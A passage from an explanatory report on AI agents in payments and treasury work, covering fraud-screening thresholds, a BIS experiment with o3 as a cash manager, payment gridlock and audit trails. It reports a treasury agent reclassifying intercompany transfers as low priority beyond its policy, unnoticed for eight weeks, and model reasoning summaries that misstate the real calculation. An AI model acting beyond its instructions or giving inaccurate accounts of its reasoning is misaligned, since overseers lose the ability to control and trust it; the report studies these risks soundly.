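which is the same as p > C / (L + C).

If a fraud would cost $200 and a mistaken refusal costs $8, the threshold is 8/208, or about 3.8%. That is roughly 250 times the average risk of a European card payment, yet at the threshold the issuer still refuses 25 genuine payments for each fraud it stops. Payments with higher scores contain more fraud, so the overall ratio is better, but even with a perfectly chosen threshold the issuer will turn away many honest customers. The calculation also requires the model's scores to be real probabilities, so that about 4% of the payments it rates at 4% turn out to be fraudulent.

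Now take a $200,000 transfer that nobody can recall. Suppose an employee can check it by phoning the customer, which costs $30, and that the call always catches the fraud. The check is worthwhile when

p × $200,000 > $30

so when p exceeds 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. By coincidence, 0.015% is also the share of European card payments that were fraudulent in 2024. A risk that is merely average for a card payment is enough to justify phoning about this transfer.

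| | Card payment | Large transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if fraud gets through | $200 | $200,000 |
| Cheapest useful precaution | Decline, at $8 per good customer refused | Human review, at $30 |
| Use it when the probability of fraud exceeds | 3.8% | 0.015% |
| Suitable autonomy level | Act alone | Act with approval above the threshold |

The same $30 review would never be worth its cost for the card payment. When the probability of fraud is 3.8%, approving and declining both cost $7.69 on average, and at any other probability one of them costs less, so a review would have to cost under $7.69 to be worth considering. Declining the transfer isn't a good substitute for a phone call, because a failed house purchase or a missed supplier payment can cost far more than $8.

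Reversibility lowers L. If the bank could usually recover 90% of the $200,000, the expected loss from a fraud would fall to $20,000 and the review threshold would rise to 0.15%. A less effective reviewer also raises the threshold. With the full $200,000 at risk, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of frauds, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, would be worth the $30 cost only when the probability of fraud is above 0.11%, and most frauds would still get through.

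### Auditing millions of outcomes instead of one decision

An auditor can examine an automated system by reconstructing a single decision, such as why the bank declined a customer's card, or by checking outcomes over many decisions. Card screening relies mostly on outcomes, including how much fraud got through, how many good customers complained and whether the estimated probabilities matched what happened.

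This works because there are so many similar cases. An issuer that handles a million payments a day would see about 4,500 frauds a month at the European average rate of 0.015%. If the frauds were independent, chance alone would rarely move that total by more than about 3%, so a 10% rise would stand out. A treasury that sends ten $200,000 transfers a week would need about 20,000 transfers in a row without a fraud, which would take 38 years, to be 95% confident that its fraud rate was below 0.015%. Its auditor has to look at individual decisions because there are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

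EU payment law lets software decide which online payments skip a security check, as long as the payment firm's measured fraud rate stays within set limits. Customers normally have to prove their identity in two ways when they pay online, but a firm may skip this if its software rates a payment as low-risk. For card payments of up to €500, it may do so only if its fraud rate on remote card payments is no higher than 0.01%. The limit is 0.06% for payments up to €250 and 0.13% for payments up to €100. A firm that exceeds a limit for two quarters in a row has to stop using the exemption for payments in that range.

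Firms used this exemption for about 29% of the remote card payments they processed without two-step authentication in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. The fraud rate on the exempted payments was 0.08% to 0.09% by value, almost the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments. That is unimpressive for payments rated low-risk, although they also lacked the protection of authentication.

Supervisors have other reasons to tolerate this much autonomy. The software can only approve, decline or ask for another check. Cardholders have a reason to read their statements and complain, so most frauds come to light within weeks. The law also determines who pays. British victims of unauthorised fraud have legal protection against losses, FF News reports, and UK Finance says banks refund almost all card fraud cases. The EU's AI Act leaves fraud detection off its list of high-risk uses. *Agent Reliability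 Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author used to head a US banking regulator, uses card-fraud decisions as its example of the highest level of autonomy.

However, the rules on losses are less reliable than they sound. Across Europe, customers and other payment users bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024. Their share often exceeded 70% in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania, while payment firms in Ireland bore over 80%. The EBA and ECB suggest that countries may interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" differently. When customers bear the losses, issuers have less reason to catch fraud.

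### Unexplained refusals, uneven errors and missing outcomes

A shopper whose card is declined rarely learns why. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) proposes that banks store an explanation for every transaction with a risk score above 0.70. The explanation would use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the inputs that produced it, and compliance staff could consult it on demand. This would help a bank answer complaints, but the 0.70 cutoff is too high. If the scores were true probabilities of fraud, a bank that declined payments at 3.8% and above would store no explanation for refusals between 3.8% and 70%, which are the most likely to be mistaken. The lack of an explanation matters more when the bank blocks a customer's only card than when she can use another.

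Errors can also fall much more heavily on some people than others. Suppose a bank mistakenly declines 0.5% of good payments overall. A group that makes 5% of those payments could face a 3% rate while everyone else faces less than 0.4%, and the average would hide the difference. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* warns about this problem and proposes measuring accuracy separately for different clusters of transactions. Such differences can arise without any intent to discriminate. Card fraud rates are about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area than for domestic ones, so a sound model will give higher risk scores to customers who often buy from abroad, including many migrants. Banks can break down mistaken refusals by customer group only if they have or can estimate the relevant personal data, which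 many are reluctant to collect.

Statistical checks also depend on knowing which transactions were fraudulent, and this information often arrives late. PersonaAgent's weekly updates use only the outcomes known by a cutoff date, which keeps later information out of the tests but means that recent frauds are missing. Some outcomes are never reported. Stripe found that card networks don't label card-testing transactions, so it had to develop its own way to identify them. An issuer also doesn't learn whether a declined payment was genuine unless the customer tells it, so a model that wrongly declines certain customers' payments might never be corrected.

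An issuer can address this last problem by approving a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline. This costs almost nothing for payments near the threshold, where approving and declining have nearly the same expected cost. It is expensive for payments with very high scores, but the issuer has less doubt about those.

### What a general-purpose agent lacks

An AI agent that handles treasury work meets few of the conditions that make card screening acceptable. It can take a broader range of actions, and with access to email and a banking portal, it can combine them in ways its designers didn't plan. Hsu and colleagues class blocking a card as partially reversible but moving funds as irreversible. The agent also changes more often, and they point out that its risks shift whenever its underlying model, tools or permissions change, so last year's results may come from what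 is effectively a different system.

The agent's mistakes are harder to count as well. If it pays an inflated but plausible invoice, the supplier has no reason to complain, and the error may never enter the statistics. Its decisions also vary more than card payments do, so a good record with routine invoices is weak evidence of how it will handle a merger or a disputed delivery. Customers have less legal protection when the agent pays by bank transfer. Users bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in Europe in 2024, and when an agent starts the payment, it may be unclear whether the customer authorised it.

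A firm can recreate some of these conditions by giving the agent a narrower job. For supplier invoices like the one for €48,000, the agent could be allowed to put payments on hold by itself, but not to release them. A mistaken hold might delay the payment by a day, and the supplier would soon ask where the money was. After a few thousand invoices, the firm could count how many holds were justified and decide whether the agent should keep that permission.

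## An experiment with a language model as a bank's cash manager

In November 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, published an experiment in which two economists had a language model act as a bank's cash manager in hypothetical scenarios. Cash managers decide when to release a bank's payments to other banks. Wrongly holding a supplier's invoice delays the supplier's payment by a few days, but a delay between banks can spread, because each bank pays partly with money it receives from the others.

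### Liquidity costs money and so does delay

To send a payment through an RTGS system, a bank needs enough money in its account at the central bank to cover the full amount. This money is called liquidity. In most countries, a bank can obtain it for the day by pledging collateral, such as government bonds, to the central bank. This has a cost because the bank can't use the collateral for anything else in the meantime. In *Intraday Liquidity Management*, Bech (2008) estimated the cost in the United States at 0.12% to 0.15% of the collateral's value a year, or $1.2 million to $1.5 million for $1 billion pledged all year.

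Other banks' payments are a cheaper source of funds. A bank that receives $50 million at ten o'clock can send it on a minute later, so a cash manager who waits for money to arrive needs less collateral. But waiting annoys customers, and some payments are due by a set time that day. The cost of delay is hard to measure, and Bech notes that little is known about it.

Cash managers have to decide how much liquidity to secure before the day starts and how fast to release payments during it. Fixed rules already handle many small, non-urgent payments. The harder decisions depend on guesses about what customers will ask for and what other banks will send.

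### Three questions for o3

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked o3, an OpenAI model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, to make such decisions. They gave it no training in payments and no details of any real system. Each prompt told o3 to pretend to be a bank's cash manager, described a situation in a few sentences and asked for a brief answer. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, in a new ChatGPT session each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

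| Situation | o3's usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10. Two $1 payments are waiting, and an urgent $10 payment may come up in the next period. | Hold both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10. Payments of $1 and $2 are waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 in this period and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the next. | Send the $1, hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
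| The bank must choose its starting liquidity for a day with several likely payments in and out. | $5 | 8 of 10 |

The exceptions were all on the cautious side. In one run, o3 held both the $1 and $2 payments, and in two runs it chose more than $5 of starting liquidity.

Aldasoro and Desai conclude that the agent "closely replicates key prudential cash-management practices". They did not ask human cash managers the same questions or calculate which answer would have been cheapest. The calculations are simple enough to do by hand, and the results are more mixed than their conclusion.

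### Holding back $2 for a payment that may never come

Suppose that delaying an ordinary payment by one period costs d per dollar, that delaying an urgent one costs m times as much, and that no money comes in. Holding the two $1 payments then costs 2d for certain. Sending them leaves $8, which is useless for an urgent $10 payment, since an RTGS system settles a payment in full or not at all. If the urgent payment comes up with probability p, sending the small ones has an expected cost of 10 × m × d × p. Holding them is cheaper when

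10 × m × d × p > 2 × d

which is the same as m > 0.2 / p.

The researchers ran this prompt with eight different probabilities. Six of them are enough to show the pattern.

| Chance of the urgent payment | Runs in which o3 held both payments | Holding is cheaper if delaying an urgent dollar costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 0.4 times an ordinary one |
| 10% | 10 of 10 | 2 times |
| 1% | 10 of 10 | 20 times |
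| 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 40 times |
| 0.25% | 9 of 10 | 80 times |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 200 times |

(If the urgent payment does come up, the two held payments have to wait even longer, which adds 0.2 to each multiple.)

At 50%, o3 was right to hold the payments even if the $10 was no more pressing than the rest. At 0.1%, holding them makes sense only if an urgent dollar is 200 times as costly to delay as an ordinary one. Some payments may be that urgent, for instance if missing a deadline would make a large securities trade fail. But the prompt didn't include delay costs, so o3 had to assume them.

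Aldasoro and Desai count this as an advantage over older methods, in which programmers had to specify every cost before a system could learn to be cautious. It is also a problem for a bank, because o3 acted on a cost that nobody there would have chosen or seen written down. It held the payments in every run down to 0.5%, so it behaved as if urgency multiplied the cost of delay by at least 40. An auditor could have read a fixed rule that always keeps $10 in reserve, and that rule would have given the same answer in all ten runs.

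The researchers also scaled the amounts up to billions and replaced "urgent" with words such as "important" and "priority". The answer stayed the same every time, as it should when only the scale changes. The result for "important" is less reassuring, because an important payment can often wait until the afternoon.

### The whole risk for half the benefit

With payments of $1 and $2 waiting, o3 usually chose to send the $1, which leaves the bank with $9. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank has $11 and can make the urgent payment; otherwise it is $1 short.

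If the bank sends the $2 payment instead, it has $8 left, or $10 once the inflow arrives. The urgent payment then fails in exactly the same circumstances as before, but twice as much money has gone out on time. If delay is charged per dollar, o3 chose the worse of the two options. Holding both payments until the inflow arrived and then sending the $2 payment would have been better still, because it puts the urgent payment at no risk. Aldasoro and Desai call o3's choice "not fully optimal".

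o3 showed a more serious weakness when the researchers varied the chance of the inflow in this prompt between 10% and 95%. It kept the same answer until the chance exceeded 90%. With a 90% chance of the inflow, sending the $1 creates a 5% chance that the bank can't make the urgent payment (0.1 × 0.5). With a 10% chance, that risk rises to 45% (0.9 × 0.5), which is far too high to accept just to send one dollar early. o3 should therefore have changed its answer as the inflow became less likely, but the researchers describe the answer as conservative and its stability as a strength.

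### A sound decision with a wrong reason

The prompt about starting liquidity is the most realistic of the three. The bank buys liquidity before the day begins, at a cost of 1.5%. In the first period, it has a $5 payment to send, which costs 1% to delay, and a 99% chance of receiving $5. In the second, it has a 90% chance of having to send an urgent $10 payment, which costs 1.5% to delay, and again a 99% chance of receiving $5. In the final period, it must clear any remaining payments, borrowing if necessary at a rate above 1.5%. After 55 seconds, o3 recommended starting with $5.

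We can check this by assuming that the borrowing rate is 2%, that the bank sends each payment as soon as it has the money, and that it can use an inflow in the period it arrives.

| Starting liquidity | Upfront cost | Chance of being short for the urgent payment | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 90% | 22.7 cents |
| $5 | 7.5 cents | 1.8% | 7.9 cents |
| $10 | 15 cents | 0.009% | 15.0 cents |

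So $5 is the best choice unless the borrowing rate exceeds about 80%. Holding back the first payment would reduce the cost of starting with nothing, but that cost would still be at least 14 cents.

The reason on record is wrong, however. ChatGPT displays a summary of the model's reasoning, and this one puts the probability of having to borrow, if the inflows fail in both periods, at 0.00045. In fact one failure is enough. After sending the first $5, the bank has nothing left and needs both inflows to reach $10. The chance that the urgent payment comes up and at least one inflow fails is

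0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.0179

or about 1.8%, forty times the recorded figure. Nor is 0.00045 the chance that both inflows fail and the urgent payment comes up, which is 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.00009. Multiplying that by $5 does give 0.00045, and this is the average amount, in dollars, that a bank starting with $10 would have to borrow. Perhaps o3 worked out that sum and then mistook it for a probability.

Over a bank's 250 business days a year, a 1.8% risk means four or five shortfalls, whereas the recorded risk of 0.00045 means about one every nine years. A risk manager who relied on the record would arrange far too little emergency credit, even though the $5 was correct. And since a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, correcting the number in the record wouldn't prove that the next decision will be sound.

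The $5 also depends on an assumption about when the bank can use an inflow, which a human cash manager would probably have asked about. If the bank can use it only in the following period, starting with $5 and paying promptly costs about 21 cents, while starting with $10 costs about 15 cents.

A short deterministic program can compare the options exactly and show each step, so the bank doesn't need a language model for this arithmetic, even though newer models may well get it right. A language model is more useful before the calculation, for tasks such as reading a client's message and working out that a payment has to arrive by noon.

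### Odd instructions in a web form

The researchers then gave the model more independence by having ChatGPT's Agent mode, which can operate web pages, fill in and submit a multiple-choice questionnaire they had written in Google Forms. Most questions resembled the earlier prompts. The last ones described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sends $1 million to $5 million at a time. The agent could choose to process, defer, verify or flag them.

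The agent completed the form without help and tended to ask for human intervention when an instruction looked like an error or fraud. Aldasoro and Desai report no counts, so it's unclear how often it did this or whether it also stopped ordinary payments. The form also made caution easy by listing "verify" and "flag" as options. In a live payment queue, the agent would have to notice the problem without such a hint. A fixed rule that flags any transfer above five times the client's usual maximum would also have caught the $50 million transfer. A better test would use normal-sized transfers with something subtly wrong in the instructions.

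### How far the results reach

Ten runs per question are too few to establish reliability. An agent that deviated a quarter of the time would still give the same answer in all ten runs about one time in eighteen. The situations also contain at most a handful of payments and state every probability, whereas a cash manager has to estimate the probabilities from a long and changing queue. The experiment involved no real system, and the agent could not move money.

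By the time the paper came out, ChatGPT's web version no longer explicitly offered o3. The researchers repeated key scenarios with its successor, GPT-5, and report consistent results, though they again give no counts. A bank that had used o3 through the website would already have had trouble replaying the model's decisions.

Aldasoro and Desai classify the three prompts as a test of an "assistant", which proposes actions for a human cash manager to carry out. This matches the recommend level. They place the web form one step higher because the agent acted without further instructions, but submitting a questionnaire is poor evidence that the agent could safely release payments.

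Aldasoro and Desai have since made more modest claims. In the journal version, they describe the recommendations as "broadly consistent" with cash-management practice and suggest that such models may assist with routine decisions, whereas the working paper suggested automating them. In a policy brief based on the experiment, they advise banks to start with low-risk work such as queues of non-urgent payments, keep humans firmly in the loop, and simulate many agents together before any system-wide use. Desai has also co-written a 2026 conference paper on simulating many agents together, *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems*.

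The simulations matter because the experiment had only one agent, and the 99% chance of receiving $5 was an assumption. In a real system, that $5 is another bank's outgoing payment, which that bank's cash manager may be holding back.

### When every bank waits

Economists have studied this problem for over twenty years with a model from *The intraday liquidity management game* (Bech and Garratt, 2003). In Bech's later version for systems with collateral, two banks start the day with no money, and each must pay the other $1 that morning or afternoon. Obtaining $1 of liquidity costs C per half-day, and delaying the payment until the afternoon costs D.

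| | Bank B pays in the morning | Bank B pays in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A pays in the morning** | A: C, B: C | A: 2C, B: D |
| **Bank A pays in the afternoon** | A: D, B: 2C | A: C + D, B: C + D |

If A and B both pay in the morning, each needs liquidity for half a day. If only A pays in the morning, it needs liquidity for the whole day, while B can wait and pay with the dollar it got from A. If both wait, each bears the cost of delay and still has to obtain liquidity in the afternoon.

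Let C be 3 cents and D be 2 cents. If B pays in the morning, A's cost is 3 cents if it also pays in the morning and 2 if it waits. If B pays in the afternoon, A's cost is 6 cents if it pays in the morning and 5 if it waits. So A should wait whatever B does, and B should wait for the same reason. When both wait, each bank's cost is 5 cents, although it would be only 3 if both paid in the morning. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It arises whenever liquidity costs more than delay. If delay costs more, both banks pay in the morning.

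Bech calls this outcome a form of gridlock, in which payments wait for other payments. In a simpler case, A owes B $5, B owes C $5 and C owes A $5, but none of them has any money, so each must be paid before it can pay.

Caution can have the same effect even when paying early is in everyone's interest. Bech also models a system like the US system of the time, where the central bank charged a fee for overdrafts. If both banks pay in the morning, their payments cancel out and neither owes a fee. A bank that pays early while the other waits owes a fee of, say, 5 cents, and waiting always costs 2 cents. Paying early is then worthwhile only if the bank is more than 60% sure that the other will too, because at 60% the expected fee is (1 − 0.6) × 5 = 2 cents, the same as the cost of waiting. A cautious bank may prefer to wait and lose 2 cents for certain.

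The game leaves out o3's reason for holding payments back, which was that an urgent one might come up. But a missing payment affects the receiving bank in the same way whatever the sender's motive. Suppose many banks become more cautious, and the chance of each $5 inflow in the starting-liquidity problem falls from 99% to 80%. A bank that starts with $5 is now short for its urgent payment 32% of the time instead of 1.8%. At 80%, starting with $10 costs about the same as starting with $5, and below that it costs less. Each bank then needs twice as much liquidity to make the same payments, even though every cash manager has responded sensibly.

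### Agents that act alike

Human cash managers face these incentives too, but they differ in temperament, experience and their employers' rules. Banks that all use the same few AI models may lose some of that variety. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) warn that agents built on similar models with similar goals could time or route payments in the same way. Synchronised payments would raise the demand for liquidity during the day and could strain the system's capacity to settle. They consider this a reason for public intervention, because each bank would bear only part of the harm from the congestion it helped to cause.

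This warning is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. Davidovic and Tourpe reason from trading algorithms that react to the same market signals, and they present no data on payment agents that behaved alike. They also overstate the BIS experiment when they cite it as showing that AI agents can independently manage liquidity within RTGS systems, which o3 did not do. Still, o3 gave the same answer in all ten runs of the question with two $1 payments, so ten banks that asked it the same question would probably all have held their payments back at once.

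Davidovic and Tourpe's main safeguard is to separate three functions. An agent may interpret goals and propose payments, deterministic software decides whether each proposal is authorised, and the settlement system carries out the authorised ones without any AI. This would stop many bad payments, but it does less about payments the agent fails to propose, because the software checks only proposed payments.

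It would also help to set the opposite kind of limit, a minimum amount that must be sent by a certain time. Bech describes such a rule in Britain, where banks had to send on average half of the day's payments by value by noon and three quarters by 2:30 p.m. A bank could set a stricter rule for its agent, for example by having separate software release any ordinary payment the agent has held for an hour, as long as the money is available.

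Human approval has a drawback here too, because waiting for a person delays the payment and can add to liquidity risk. Davidovic and Tourpe acknowledge this, though they want people to approve high-value or high-risk transactions. Shutting an agent down could do more damage. Merrouche and Schanz (2009), in *Banks' intraday liquidity management during operational outages*, studied what happens in CHAPS when a bank can receive payments but can't send them. If the other banks don't watch their outgoing payments closely, that bank may absorb liquidity from the whole system. A bank that switches off its payment agent without a replacement would be in the same position, so it needs a simple rule or a trained employee ready to take over the queue.

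### Whether agents could coordinate better than people

Agents could plausibly reduce gridlock. In the game with overdraft fees, the banks' only problem is that neither knows what the other will do. Using the same model could help, because if both banks knew that it paid early when it predicted that the other bank would too, they could settle in the morning at no cost. Agents could also exchange plans all day, which human cash managers have little time to do. Bech points out that in some experiments, people coordinated better when they could simply announce what they intended to do.

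Larger pools of money also reduce idle liquidity. *AgentBank* (2026), a proposal for a bank serving AI agents that pay each other on a blockchain, estimates that pooling would reduce it by 52% to 77% compared with giving each agent its own funded wallet. A bank in an RTGS system has much less to gain because it already makes all its customers' payments from common funds.

Communication also helps less in the prisoner's dilemma, because each bank would still save a cent by promising to pay in the morning and then waiting. An agent instructed to minimise its own bank's costs therefore has a reason to break its promise. Real banks deal with each other every day and can hold back payments to a partner that keeps paying late, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Whether agents would learn to cooperate or to exploit each other in these conditions depends on their instructions and on how far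 ahead they plan. The BIS experiment didn't test either factor.

Settlement systems already have a remedy that doesn't depend on trust. An offsetting mechanism finds queued payments that cancel each other out and settles them together. In the example with three banks, it would find the circle of $5 debts and clear them all at once, with no collateral. If it runs in the morning, Bech's two banks each pay nothing when both send early, so neither gains by waiting for the other. Jurgilas and Martin find in a model of collateral-based systems that this saves collateral, encourages banks to submit payments earlier and always leaves them better off overall. The mechanism can be fully deterministic, and it works whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent submitted the payments. An agent could help by queuing payments early instead of holding them inside the bank, which doesn't require authority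 to decide when they settle.

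## Treasury agents and the record of their decisions

A corporate treasury has a simpler version of the bank cash manager's problem. Every day it must decide how much money to leave in each account for coming payments and how much to move somewhere that earns interest. The account may be overdrawn if it leaves too little, and the company earns less interest if it leaves too much. Treasury staff have long made this decision with spreadsheets and fixed rules, and software companies now sell AI agents to help with it.

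### What treasury agents do in 2026

Treasury agents forecast how much money will enter and leave each account. They propose or carry out transfers of idle balances, known as sweeps. They also match invoices, build payment files and hold any payments that look suspicious. There is little public evidence about live use, and much of it comes from vendors.

In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a live system. Most of them work at the payments company Ant International, but they don't name the institution that uses the system. The system manages 27 accounts in hourly steps, and staff review its recommendations. It uses reinforcement learning rather than a language model, which means it learns by trial and error which actions work well.

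In a test on past data covering 94 business days, the system would have earned 8.25% more a day, after shortfall costs, than staff's actual decisions (uncertainty range 3.8% to 12.7%). The institution then put a different model into live use, so this figure doesn't describe the live system. Measured by amount, staff adopted about 74% of recommendations after the launch, up from 24% before. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the new model caused the rise, because the institution switched all its accounts at once and had no comparison group. The 74% rate suggests that staff weren't simply approving everything, unlike the programmers who approved 97% of their coding agent's requests.

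J.P. Morgan illustrates a more autonomous treasury with a hypothetical agent that spots a currency risk overnight, prepares a hedge and gets a treasurer's approval in nine seconds. The same article cites a survey in which half of large global companies had no AI in their treasury departments. It also mentions a real tool at the assist level, which BNY Mellon built with Google Cloud by 2021 to predict which trades would fail to settle so that staff could contact clients beforehand.

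*Agentic finance*, a guide from the treasury software vendor Kyriba, describes the closest thing to a documented failure. In late 2025 an unnamed European treasury began using an agent for daily cash positioning. Eight weeks later, internal auditors found that the agent had reclassified a series of transfers between group companies as low priority, based on past patterns. It had no policy instruction to do this, and the treasury's controls hadn't detected it. The guide also describes an agent drawing on a credit line overnight, but that story is a composite of several conversations, so it isn't evidence of an actual event.

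Neither Kyriba nor Liu and colleagues report that an agent lost money. This is weak evidence of safety, because staff reviewed the recommendations in one case and nobody noticed the agent's behaviour for eight weeks in the other. An agent that leaves too much cash idle also causes a loss, but that loss does not appear on bank statements.

### A model proposes and a program checks

In most designs for financial agents, the AI model only proposes actions and deterministic software decides, as Davidovic and Tourpe recommend for payments. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls the aim "bounded autonomy", which means widening the range of actions a firm can safely delegate without giving the agent general freedom. J.P. Morgan proposes writing a treasury's approval thresholds, payment holds and sweep rules as code, so that staff can test each version before using it.

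For a sweep, the checking program would confirm that both accounts are on a permitted list, that the amount is within the limits and that a person has approved it if necessary. But suppose the daily limit is $15 million and an agent submits two requests for $11 million at the same moment. If the program checks both before it records either, both pass and the agent transfers $22 million. *AESP* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents' spending, prevents this by checking the running total and reserving the amount in one step. It keeps totals for the day, the week and the month, so an agent also can't evade the limit by splitting a transfer.

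AESP approves a request if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so a forgotten emergency policy that permits $30 million would override the $15 million limit. AESP requires a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions, but a treasury would be safer if each request had to satisfy every applicable limit.

A firm could use a second AI model as the checker. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested this with two models on 108 invented banking situations, each with explicit rules that determined the right answer. One model wrote out its decision, while the other picked from fixed categories. Each model judged every situation three times.

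| Situation | Allowed by the model that wrote its decision | Allowed by the model that picked a category |
|---|---|---|
| The rules forbade the action | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Required evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| The rules permitted the action | 106 of 106 | 67 of 107 |

The second model never allowed a forbidden action, but it allowed a third of the actions that lacked evidence and held back more than a third of the legitimate ones. It was also very consistent, and in 46 situations it gave the same wrong answer all three times. Ordinary code can apply a rule about an expiry date without such errors if it has the date. A checking model makes more sense for questions that nobody can write as a rule, such as whether a supplier's letter sounds odd.

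Khatchadourian also tested both checkers in a larger simulation of a bank's customer service. In 259 of 916 cases, the proposed action never reached the first checker because the case file exceeded a size limit. The system held those actions back, which is the right default for payments but also stops legitimate work.

### One sweep, with a sound forecast and a faulty one

Suppose an account holds $40 million and the treasury wants at least $10 million left in it after tomorrow's payments. The agent forecasts payments of $12 million with a standard deviation, the usual measure of uncertainty, of $3 million. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, 99% of outcomes lie below the average plus 2.33 standard deviations. To cover those cases, the account must keep

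$10m + $12m + 2.33 × $3m ≈ $29m

so the agent proposes moving $11 million.

Suppose someone renames the payroll file, and the forecast omits $10 million in wages as a result. The agent forecasts payments of only $2 million, with a standard deviation of $1 million, so it keeps $14.3 million and proposes moving $25.7 million. A hard limit reduces the transfer to $15 million.

| | Sound forecast | Faulty forecast, no limit | Faulty forecast, $15m limit |
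|---|---|---|---|
| Amount moved | $11m | $25.7m | $15m |
| Left before payments | $29m | $14.3m | $25m |
| Left if payments reach $19m, the true 99% level | $10m | –$4.7m | $6m |
| Chance of falling below the $10m buffer | 1% | over 99% | 16% |
| Chance of an overdraft | negligible | 22% | negligible |

Even with the limit, a wrong forecast may leave the account below its buffer, but it almost certainly won't leave it overdrawn. Taxes and dividends fall on particular days, which makes real payments more uneven than a normal distribution implies. A treasury should therefore also test its limits against its worst days on record.

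A cap on the transfer protects this account only because it started with $40 million. If it had started with $30 million, the same faulty forecast would lead to a proposed transfer of $15.7 million. The cap would reduce that to $15 million, leaving $15 million in the account and a 16% chance of an overdraft. A rule that at least $25 million must remain would limit the transfer to $5 million. A minimum balance is therefore safer than a transfer cap, and a treasury can easily use both.

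The program could also refuse the $25.7 million and call a person, instead of trimming it to $15 million. A proposal so far above the limit suggests that something is wrong, and leaving $11 million in the account overnight costs only about $1,200 at 4% annual interest.

Waiting can even improve the decision. Liu and colleagues show that it helps to deal first with the options about to expire and leave the others until better information arrives, as long as the information is worth more than what is lost by waiting. If most of tomorrow's payment files arrive by mid-afternoon and the standard deviation falls to $1 million, the account needs only $24.3 million and the treasury can move $15.7 million. The $15 million limit would then block a sound proposal, but a person could quickly approve it.

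The proposal can come from a deterministic planner instead of a learned model. In Liu and colleagues' artificial test with ten accounts, a planner that used the same kind of forecasts scored –206, while their best learned system scored –294 (closer to zero is better). They haven't yet tried such a planner in the live setting, which has more accounts and forecasts that change every hour. But for a single sweep, a treasury could reasonably use AI only for the forecast and leave the rest to a deterministic planner.

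### What the audit trail must hold

Limits would not have caught the agent's error in Kyriba's story, because nothing suggests that the reclassified transfers broke any. Finding that kind of error requires an audit trail. If the account fell to $8 million after the faulty sweep and an auditor asked why, she would need these records.

| Record | What it would show about this sweep |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their source and time | The $40m balance, the payment files the agent read and the absence of the payroll file |
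| Versions and settings | The forecasting model, any language model, its instructions and tools, and the limits in force |
| Forecast and proposal | Payments of $2m, a standard deviation of $1m and a proposed transfer of $25.7m |
| Every attempted action | The refused request for $25.7m and the permitted one for $15m |
| Authority | Who set the limit and the buffer, and who allowed the agent to make sweeps at all |
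| Approval, if any | Who approved the transfer, when, and what was on the screen |
| Outcome | The bank's confirmation and the payments that actually left |

A log of completed transfers would show an unremarkable $15 million and omit the refused request to move $25.7 million, which would lead a reviewer to the forecast. To capture such refusals, *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, records a permission decision for every attempted action, including those it blocks. Kyriba adds that the auditor needs to know who authorised that category of action, and up to what amount, as well as which employee clicked "approve".

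Even a detailed log can be wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports several faults in the logs of its own experiments. The logs recorded a randomness setting of zero for requests to Claude models, although the software had never sent that setting. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default without marking it as one. It also rewrote some logs and left the tools' results blank. A treasury's logs could have similar faults, since these occurred even in research on replaying agents.

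Comparing logs with each other won't reveal missing entries. In DFAH-Bench, Khatchadourian copied the records of 48 runs and deleted either the first tool call or all of them from the copies. The damaged copies still agreed perfectly with one another, and all passed a format check. A check for required tools caught half of them. Only a comparison with a separate record, kept by the software that ran the tools, caught them all. That software ran in the same process as the logger, so one fault could have affected both. A treasury's bank statements are a better second record because the agent can't write to them.

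Someone could also alter a log later. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for an agent's "black box", points out that a log anyone can edit isn't evidence. A common remedy is to store a short digital fingerprint of each entry inside the next one, so that an entry changed later no longer matches its fingerprint. This can show that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that it was complete or true to begin with.

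### Why identical requests can get different answers

With a good record, the auditor might want to run the agent again to see whether it would propose the same transfer. An agent that uses a language model may not, even if she enters exactly the same words.

One reason is sampling. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every candidate. It usually picks at random among the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of zero the model always takes the most likely candidate.

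Zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical answers, because providers process several customers' requests together in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at zero temperature gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

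The model itself may also have changed. Providers replace old versions, which is easy to document, but NovaFabric warns that they can change a model or the way they route requests to it without notice. These silent changes are harder to prove. Han tested dated releases and says this doesn't show silent changes within one version.

Providers can also remove the settings a replay needs. When Han asked Claude Opus 5 to run at zero temperature, the service rejected the request because it no longer supports the setting. A treasury whose controls required zero temperature would have had to change them.

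### How often financial agents repeat themselves

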